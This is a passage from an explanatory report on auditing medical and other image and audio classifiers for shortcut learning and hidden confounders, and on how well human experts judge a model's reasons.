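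Knowing that a classifier uses hair also doesn't explain how it learned to. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, suggests that a training set might have contained many confirmed melanomas on hairy skin. A perception expert could check this hypothesis by counting such images in the training data.

Heatmaps would not have revealed most of this. The team made them with three popular methods and learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even that result varied by method.

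### Checking the pink tint

A pair of counterfactual images usually differs in several ways. The method is meant to change only what affects the classifier, but a reader can't tell from the pair whether each difference had an effect. The team therefore wanted to change one attribute at a time in real images. They couldn't do this reliably for most attributes. For example, no available tool could add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. They could do it for colour, because a formula can shift colour by a known amount.

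The researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in various directions and reran the five classifiers. The results matched the dermatologists' readings. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change for any classifier and colour was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other ways of shifting the colour gave similar results.

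The dermatologists had recorded "pinker background skin", which could mean inflammation, but the tint often covered the whole image. In the experiment, a uniform shift in colour reproduced the effect, which suggests the tint came from lighting or the camera's colour balance. The model's output for the same mole could therefore differ between clinics with different lamps.

This is good evidence for the colour finding and some evidence that the dermatologists' readings were reliable in general. It doesn't confirm the findings about hair, grooves or pigment networks, which still depend on the readings and the generator's design.

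### Agreement with dermatologists and accuracy

For each pair of images, the dermatologists first said which looked more like melanoma, and the team used these answers to measure how closely each classifier agreed with them. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything worse. ModelDerm had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both collections, but it wasn't the most accurate classifier. SIIM-ISIC, for example, was more accurate on the clinical photographs, even though its training data had included none.

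A classifier can agree with dermatologists by this measure and still be inaccurate, because kappa here records whether the changes that make the classifier more likely to predict melanoma also make a dermatologist more suspicious. A classifier can respond to darker pigment in the right direction but give it too much weight, or combine it badly with other signs. It can also agree with dermatologists on the main sign and still use a bad reason. Scanoma misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Reviewers therefore need to measure accuracy separately. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third collection, of 282 photographs with varied skin tones and some rare conditions, which had not been public when the team obtained the models.

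### What the audit could not settle

The study used only two dermatologists, and both co-authored it. They usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared, so DeGrave advises against fine-grained comparisons of the frequencies. The shuffling prevented them from favouring a particular classifier, but it couldn't remove expectations they shared about what such classifiers do. A specialist in dermoscopy might have concentrated on other signs, and another team might have grouped the descriptions differently.

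The readers could report only what they could see and name. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, so a classifier may use patterns that medicine has no word for. Free text makes it easier to record an unexpected feature but doesn't help with one that nobody notices. Generators of this type are also poor at making large changes of shape, so if reviewers rarely record a difference in a mole's size, this is weak evidence that the classifier ignores size. Sutures and plasters appeared too rarely in the images for the audit to reveal much about them.

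The most serious ambiguity concerned skin colour. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. Sometimes only the edge of the lesion or a shadow was darker, but sometimes all the skin was. A patient with darker skin, a dim room or a different camera setting can produce that change, and the generators didn't separate these causes. The team tried to separate them by changing the brightness of real photographs in three ways, but the results depended heavily on the method.

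If the classifiers respond to skin tone itself, they may call more lesions malignant in people with darker skin. These patients may also be worse off if the classifiers respond to lighting, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. The remedy depends on the cause, since better lighting would do little about a direct dependence on skin tone. To tell the two causes apart, a team could photograph the same patients under several controlled lights.

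### Sorting findings in a panel

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google, gave more attention to sorting. The group reviewed classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, has many internal settings that each control some aspect of an image. Software raises and lowers each setting, measures the effect on the classifier and keeps the settings with the largest effects. Reviewers then see one attribute change at a time, so a striking change can't hide a subtle one, as it might in the dermatology pairs. Experts could see some of the changes but not describe them. The group warns that such generators work less well on varied material such as clinical skin photographs.

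*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine-member panel that interpreted the results: a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, two social scientists, a researcher who studied how people use medical devices, and the AI researchers. The clinicians and AI researchers first put each attribute into plain words and proposed a medical explanation. The other three then looked for evidence for and against it, including ways the data could have produced the link. After that, the full panel discussed why the attribute might be useful to the classifier and agreed on one of four categories for it.

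| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Known association | Fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye, for low haemoglobin |
| Known, but may need further statistical study | Wider veins in the retina, for smoking |
| New association that needs investigation | Paler eyelid edges, for high blood sugar |
| Probable confounding or other bias | Eyeliner, for low haemoglobin |

The eyeliner case shows why the panel needed more than clinicians. The clinicians pointed out that menstruation can cause anaemia, so eyeliner might help a classifier find people with low haemoglobin. This could explain the link, but it doesn't make eyeliner a sign of anaemia. The social scientists and the device researcher asked whether the link would survive in a dataset containing only women, or one with other skin tones and lighter eyeliner. Lang and colleagues reported that the same attribute also raised the classifier's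 estimate that the patient was female, which supports the suspicion that sex confounds the link.

Checking the data can sometimes show that the experts' expectations were wrong. One classifier predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, partly from the apparent position of the collarbones. The panel suspected that this position reflected whether patients were standing up or in bed for the X-ray, since it differs between the two. From what they knew about hospital admissions, they expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, which would have produced the opposite association. But Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, report that the mix of patients in this dataset differed between the two types of X-ray in the direction the classifier's behaviour suggested. The classifier could therefore have learned the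 association from this imbalance, but to show that it did, the researchers would have to retrain it on data without the imbalance.

Unlike the dermatologists, these clinicians knew what each classifier predicted when they proposed explanations. A panel could combine the strengths of both reviews if its clinicians described each change before learning the classifier's task. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that suitable panels are hard to assemble and that a discussion among people of unequal standing needs a good facilitator.

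### Testing the review itself

Apart from the red dot, the dermatology audit had few known answers to check its method against. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) supplied some in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained classifiers to recognise a single sign, such as an atypical pigment network, which an audit of the classifier ought to name. Their generator had an adjustable setting for each of seven signs on a dermatological checklist.

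The first attempt failed. A classifier trained to detect a blue-whitish veil responded more to the settings for blood vessels and pigmentation, because the images selected for the veil also differed in other signs. Rahman and colleagues then matched the training images so that they differed mainly in one sign. The audit identified the correct sign in all 16 new classifiers, compared with 11 for the concept-scoring method TCAV. A second set of labels confirmed this result for three of the four signs, but there were too few images to test the fourth.

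They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, from which no classifier could learn what melanoma looks like. Eleven of these still responded most to the pigmentation setting, though on average only about a quarter as strongly as the real melanoma classifiers. Reviewers who reported only the largest response would have concluded that these classifiers relied on a recognised sign of cancer. A perception expert can prevent this mistake by putting a few classifiers trained on shuffled labels through the same review.

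Turning up pigmentation raised the score in all 15 real melanoma classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. Changing colour alone also changed the scores. Both results agree with the 2023 audit. But the pigmentation setting also changed other signs, and it raised one model's estimate of the blue-whitish veil more than its estimate of irregular pigmentation. No dermatologist examined the generated images, so it is unclear whether a doctor would recognise what the setting adds.

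Expert time is expensive, so some researchers use software in the expert's place. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI model instead of a radiologist to review features used to detect a collapsed lung. The AI model receives the five training X-rays in which a feature is most active, with the active area marked, and scores the feature from 0 for real evidence to 10 for a spurious cue. Its instructions list spurious cues, including chest drains, electrodes and image borders. Someone with medical knowledge still has to write this list and check a sample of the scores.

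*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes some experiments in which a person only accepts or discards each counterfactual image. This is faster than writing free text but leaves no record of what the person saw. The study also includes a "teacher" that accepts or discards images at random, which is a useful control for testing whether an expert's judgement improves a model more than random decisions do.

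### The equivalent in automated driving

Safety researchers have proposed similar collaborations for automated driving, called evidence workstreams, each with four roles. A method developer builds a remedy for a known weakness of the perception system, such as poor detection in rain. A test engineer designs a test of the remedy, and a data engineer checks that there are enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. A safety engineer helps choose the measure of success and decides whether the result can serve as evidence in the safety case. If the remedy fails, the team combines it with others or picks a new one from a shared catalogue.

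A written requirement is the equivalent of the dermatologist's three lists. "Detect a pedestrian" is too vague to test, so the team has to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, and how much of the body may be hidden. In one example from the proposal, an analyst plotted how well a network detected each pedestrian against the person's height in the image. Taller figures were generally easier to detect, but the network did badly on some of them. When the analyst opened those images, several showed people on bicycles, which suggested that the network handled cyclists poorly.

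That example shows where the detector fails but not which feature causes the failure. The network might respond to the movement of legs or to the absence of a bicycle frame, and a team could only tell which by testing it on altered images. The driving procedure also has no blind reading, but it does require a team to agree on a measure of success and check the amount of data before testing, which the dermatology audit did not do for its findings. A driving team could add a blind step with little extra work by showing a safety specialist pairs of altered road scenes without revealing which one the detector had reported as containing a pedestrian.

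### A review sheet for one finding

A team can record each finding on a single sheet. The example below applies the five steps to DeepDerm's response to pink images. Its first entry is a reconstruction because the dermatologists did not write their lists in advance. They compared the findings with medical practice afterwards.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule (domain experts) | A pink tint across the whole image must not matter, because lighting and camera settings can cause it. |
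| Evidence (perception experts) | Benign and malignant versions of 100 dermoscopic images |
| Blind reading (two dermatologists) | When the versions differed in pinkness, the pinker one was usually the benign one. |
| Sorting (both) | Probable shortcut, important enough to confirm |
| Confirmation (perception experts) | Shifting the colour of 20,260 real images towards pink lowered the melanoma score. Two other methods of shifting colour agreed. |
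| Still unknown | How many melanomas DeepDerm would miss under pinker light, and which part of the training data created the link |
| Next step | Photograph the same lesions under several lamps and count the changed diagnoses. |

The blind reading and the experiment both showed the opposite effect for Scanoma, so the same pink light that could make DeepDerm miss a melanoma could make Scanoma raise a false alarm.

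## How are unsuspected confounders and biases found?

The dermatologists who compared benign and malignant versions of moles noticed hair and skin grooves that nobody had asked them about. Such readings take a lot of expert time, so teams also need less time-consuming ways to find cues that nobody has thought to test. They can start from the training data, the model's errors, its heatmaps, or written descriptions of the parts of an input that decided the output. All these searches produce candidates that the team still has to sort and test.

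### Auditing the data

A team can look for confounders before it has a finished model by masking everything in the images that experts consider relevant, training a classifier on the rest and checking whether it can still predict the label. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of object-recognition datasets in which researchers kept only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image. Classifiers trained on these patches beat chance on every dataset.

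In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blanked out a rectangle containing the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays. Networks trained on what remained had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Simple models given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72, so the edges of the images contained more information about the labels than those three facts. A radiology resident shown X-rays without the lungs recognised only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

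These networks could learn only from the edges, so their scores show only that a cue was available. To see whether ordinary networks use it, Sourget and colleagues took networks trained on complete X-rays and tested them on altered ones. For all five conditions, the networks did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. This is a strong warning sign, although an image cut to the outline of the lungs also lacks the heart and the space where fluid collects.

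Another check is to predict where each image came from. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain scans from six research centres to 12 × 12 × 12 values and trained a simple classifier on them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for the centre but only 0.33 for the person's sex. A network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans also scored 0.95 for the centre, but so did an untrained copy with random weights. The information about the centre was therefore already in the scans, and an auditor who probed only the pretrained network might have attributed it to the network's training.

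A signature like this can act as a confounder only if the label is more common at some centres than at others, as pneumonia was in the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied. The team should therefore also count how often each label occurs at each centre, on each scanner and in each patient group.

### Comparing errors across subgroups

A data audit tends to produce many harmless candidate confounders, because almost any two hospitals differ in some way. The model's errors can help a team find the ones that matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied labels that cover several different kinds of case. A good average score on such a label can hide failures on one kind, a problem the paper calls hidden stratification.

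Sometimes an expert can list the kinds of cases to check in advance. A radiologist did this for a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. However, this approach depends on the expert thinking of the right categories.

When the radiologist reviewed the cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that a model had missed, he noticed that many showed no chest drain, the usual treatment. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

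Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by how similar the network's internal representations of them were, then compared the group with the most errors to the group with the fewest. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference a reviewer would notice quickly. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at recognising abnormal images that contained metal hardware than those showing worn joints, but hardware was about equally common in the two groups (29% and 26%).

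Comparing a model's errors across patient groups can mislead because the groups may have different diseases. If one hospital's older patients mostly have subtle fractures, a model will miss more of their fractures even if age has no effect on its output. To avoid this, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* made a similar adjustment for breast X-rays. After the adjustment, missed abnormalities were still significantly associated with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, but not with race or breast density.

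### Clustering heatmaps

A shortcut that works throughout the test set causes no errors there, so a search that starts from errors will miss it. Heatmaps can reveal such a shortcut because they also show what the model's correct decisions depend on.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model, and both were highly accurate. Their heatmaps came from a method that passes the output backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the parts that contributed to it. The scores R<sub>p</sub> of all the pixels therefore add up to the output:

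Σ<sub>p</sub> R<sub>p</sub> = f(x).

On some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner. Editing images confirmed that the older model relied on the tag. Removing it greatly lowered the model's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

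People found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same small size and groups similar ones. It also calculates how clearly the groups separate, and reviewers look first at the classes where the separation is clearest. For the older model's horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two contained the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

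SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network accepted only square images, so software filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the filling was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the network's output.

SpRAy compares where heatmaps are bright, so it treats the same cue in two positions as two strategies. This is why a single tag produced two groups. A cue that could appear anywhere, such as a ruler beside a mole, might be spread over so many groups that none of them stands out.

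### Captioning the decisive parts

Descriptions in words don't depend on where a feature occurs in the input. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses them to examine sound classifiers. The method divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of segments and records how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most influential tenth of the recording, which six audio-language models, which take in sound and write text, then describe. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. Human reviewers then assess the concepts that appear in at least three of the six lists.

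To test the method on known shortcuts, Bolaños and colleagues trained two classifiers for each of five target sounds. One was trained on data in which the target always occurred with a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and the other on data in which the second sound never occurred. The table shows the results for the classifiers trained on paired sounds. The score is the average of the share of target recordings and the share of other recordings that the classifier got right.

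| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Concept that revealed the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The scores show that the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of those. One of the six audio-language models identified the wind, but the method discarded that answer because it required three models to agree. A reviewer who played the recordings behind "Continuous Sound" could still have recognised the wind.

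The researchers report that the method never listed a second sound that a classifier hadn't learned to use, but it did produce other misleading concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list included "Explosion", apparently a misdescription of loud clapping, and "Beep", which may have been music that the method had cut off abruptly. Someone therefore has to listen to the recordings before accepting a concept as a reason. *SPELUNKA* (2026) similarly uses captions and language models to find unexpected associations in models that link images with text.

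### Tracing a known attribute

Sometimes a team suspects that an attribute such as sex influences a model but doesn't know which parts of the image are involved. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed OSCAR for this situation. It compares the network under audit with a balanced network, which learns the same task from data in which the attribute is unrelated to the label, and an attribute network, which learns to predict the attribute.

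OSCAR makes a heatmap of every test image for each network, divides the heatmaps into regions and ranks the regions of each image from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all images gives one profile per network: R<sub>T</sub> for the audited network, R<sub>B</sub> for the balanced one and R<sub>A</sub> for the attribute network. The audited and attribute networks might agree simply because the centre of an image matters for both tasks. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced profile can predict, and correlates the remainders:

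ρ = corr(R<sub>T</sub> − R̂<sub>T</sub>, R<sub>A</sub> − R̂<sub>A</sub>),

where R̂<sub>T</sub> and R̂<sub>A</sub> are the predictions from R<sub>B</sub>. A high ρ means that the audited network departs from the balanced one towards the regions that reveal the attribute.

The researchers tested OSCAR on networks they had deliberately biased. In a set of 10,000 portraits, all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. Chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs had the same imbalance, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease had a similar one. Depending on the type of network, ρ was about 0.96 or 0.85 for the portraits and 0.91 or 0.79 for the X-rays. It was 0.89 for the brain scans. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the portraits.

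OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to ρ. In the portraits, the lower part of the face contributed most, although the task was to recognise hair colour. In the X-rays, the contributions were spread out, possibly because the shadow of breast tissue covers much of the image.

These were easy cases, because a network trained on portraits of which 0.5% were exceptions could do well by recognising women. OSCAR can examine only attributes that somebody has named and recorded, and it needs images that show roughly the same thing in the same region. It also averages over the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

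Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, addressed this last problem. They apply the same comparison to each image separately, which gives one map of regions linked to the attribute and another of regions linked to the task. An algorithm then describes every image's pair of maps as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. In matrix form,

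V ≈ WH,

where each row of V contains the maps of one image, H contains the patterns (eight in most of the experiments) and W records how much of each pattern an image contains.

The experiments covered portraits, chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue slides from several hospitals and skin photographs from two sources. For the chest X-rays, the attribute maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs. In one group of portraits, the ten most typical images were mostly of blond men, and the network misclassified nine of them. For the tissue slides, both maps were generally diffuse, as expected if hospitals differ in how they stain and scan whole slides.

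The groups can also help reviewers decide which images to look at first. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of those images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of all errors, depending on the dataset and type of network, compared with 20% for a random selection.

But finding errors doesn't prove that the maps show shortcuts. The main maps used only the regions that raised the correlation between the audited and attribute networks. Maps made from the regions that lowered the correlation found slightly more errors in seven of ten comparisons. Covering the supposed shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst patient groups for some X-ray networks but widened it for the tissue slides. Like OSCAR, the method examines one known attribute at a time.

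### Sorting the candidates

A search may leave a team with dozens of candidates. To sort them, the team first has to find out which cues the model uses, and a linear probe can't show that. Probes predicted gender almost equally well from OSCAR's biased portrait network (AUC 0.982) and its balanced one (AUC 0.972), even though the balanced network was far more accurate on the group it handled worst. The team therefore has to change the cue itself, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag.

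A domain expert then judges whether the cue is a trace of a confounder, legitimate context or unclear. The hurdles in the horse pictures could be a trace of a confounder or legitimate context, depending on what the system is for. Software that sorts holiday photographs can reasonably treat them as evidence of a horse, but a system that warns drivers about loose horses has to recognise a horse against any background. "Unclear" is the right answer when the cue might be a real sign that experts don't yet know about, and the team should then record what evidence would settle the question.

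The team also has to ask whether the cue harms a particular group of people. A cue that has nothing to do with sex or age can still cause harm if it is more common in one group than another.

Earlier studies had found that models detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other, even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. One study had suspected breast shadows were the cause but ruled them out. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) grouped X-rays by the model's internal representations and compared the groups on which it did best and worst. These groups differed in how many patients had chest drains.

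The model was more confident that a lung had collapsed when a drain was present. This held in both datasets, for men and women, and for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The pattern is good evidence that the model used the drain, though patients with drains also differ in other ways. Erasing drains from X-rays would directly test whether the model used them.

The medical judgement is easy here because the drain is inserted after the diagnosis. The drain would be legitimate context only for a different task, such as finding patients who have already been treated.

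Reliance on drains harms untreated patients of either sex the most. Drains also help explain why the model's AUC differs between men and women. In one dataset, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that relies on drains would raise more false alarms for men. When the researchers evaluated the model on men and women with equal shares of drains, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. It may not have been zero, and the researchers note that differences in other diseases might contribute. But a team that had seen only the difference between the sexes could easily have looked for an anatomical cause.

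The same search found a candidate that should be classed as "unclear". For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the groups differed in how often heart-monitor cables were present. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the group with the worst results and 10% of a sample from the group with the best. Among patients with the condition, the figures were 50% and 99%. One would expect this pattern if the model treats cables as a sign of atelectasis. However, the researchers labelled the cables themselves, without medical training, and didn't repeat the evaluation with equal shares of cables.

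### When a search finds nothing

Every search method misses some confounders, and several methods can miss the same one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could detect the confounding by chest drains because a fifth of the pneumothorax cases didn't have one. If every case in the test set had had a drain, no subgroup would have revealed the problem. Comparing errors by age, sex or hospital also misses anything that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping images by a network's internal representations can miss problems too, because training encourages networks to discard differences in how images were taken. Images that share a fault of this kind may therefore not end up in the same group.

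Networks trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, show how several checks can miss the same cue. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing its size with that of the hollow in its centre. Sourget and colleagues found that networks trained on images without the disc scored close to chance, and that networks given only the disc did well. Heatmaps also highlighted the disc. These checks tested only the location of the evidence, and a further test suggested that the networks were using the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of a network trained on discs rose to 1.0.

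A team can estimate how much a negative result is worth by planting known cues, as Bolaños and colleagues did, and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model relies on a serious shortcut, and the search finds 75% of planted shortcuts without raising false alarms. If it finds nothing in the real model, the probability of a shortcut falls to

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.20.

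Planted cues are usually easy to see or hear and easy to name. If the search finds only 40% of the shortcuts that occur in practice, the probability falls only to about 0.38. The team can improve the estimate by planting cues that are harder to find, such as a faint change in contrast across the whole image, and by reporting the detection rate for each type.

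## How well do human experts judge a model's reasons?

Whatever method a team uses to find a suspicious cue, a person has to decide whether the model may rely on it. A radiologist may accept a wrong reason, perhaps because a heatmap looks convincing, or reject a right one because she has never heard of the sign the model uses. Most of the evidence is about experts accepting wrong reasons. It is usually indirect, with researchers giving doctors a faulty model and measuring how much worse their diagnoses become.

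### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases on their own, six with a model's ratings and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

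The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and, in the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to report a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the ratings with heatmaps and 231 to see the ratings alone. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

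| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps contained strong hints of the bias. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for a patient without pneumonia highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 7.2 points, would not have made up for the biased ratings.

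These clinicians were making diagnoses, not auditing a model. A clinician who sees highlighted bones in one X-ray has to guess that the model is estimating age, whereas a reviewer who compares a hundred such maps alongside the patients' ages is more likely to notice. The trial therefore doesn't justify leaving experts out of an audit, but a hospital can't rely on its doctors to catch during diagnosis what the audit missed. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar view from the researchers, that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI but can help to understand its limits.

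Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people whose task was to judge the model itself. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model f had learned the shortcut, they added the signal s to images x that the model had not assigned to that class, c, and measured how often it now did:

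P[f(x + s) = c | f(x) ≠ c].

The researchers called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all of them. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

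| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Explanations did make them more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the model. TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has named, so it is most useful to a person who knows which concept to worry about. The participants were not medical experts, and a radiologist might be more suspicious of a tag on an X-ray than they were of one on a dog picture.

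The heatmaps could also make a sound model look faulty. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the planted tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for unrelated ones. For dog pictures with a tag, the maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for faulty models, depending on the method, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for sound models, which ignored the tag. A reviewer would have seen a highlighted tag in both cases and might have rejected a sound model. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones.

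A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. Reviewers usually have no copy of the model without the shortcut to compare against, so they could still miss a difference that such a measurement detects.

### Explanations that persuade

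Written explanations are easier to read than heatmaps, but they can also mislead people more. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI model, which was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

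| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% because the model was usually right. But the explanations that helped most when it was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The written explanations rarely described nonexistent signs of disease. More often, they applied genuine criteria to ambiguous or only partly present features. For instance, when the model mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

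Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition themselves. Wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. However, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against the AI's errors. The students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right.

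*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that long experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions, but its figures don't predict error rates in a clinic because no real product produced the suggestions.

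The source of bad advice may matter less than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

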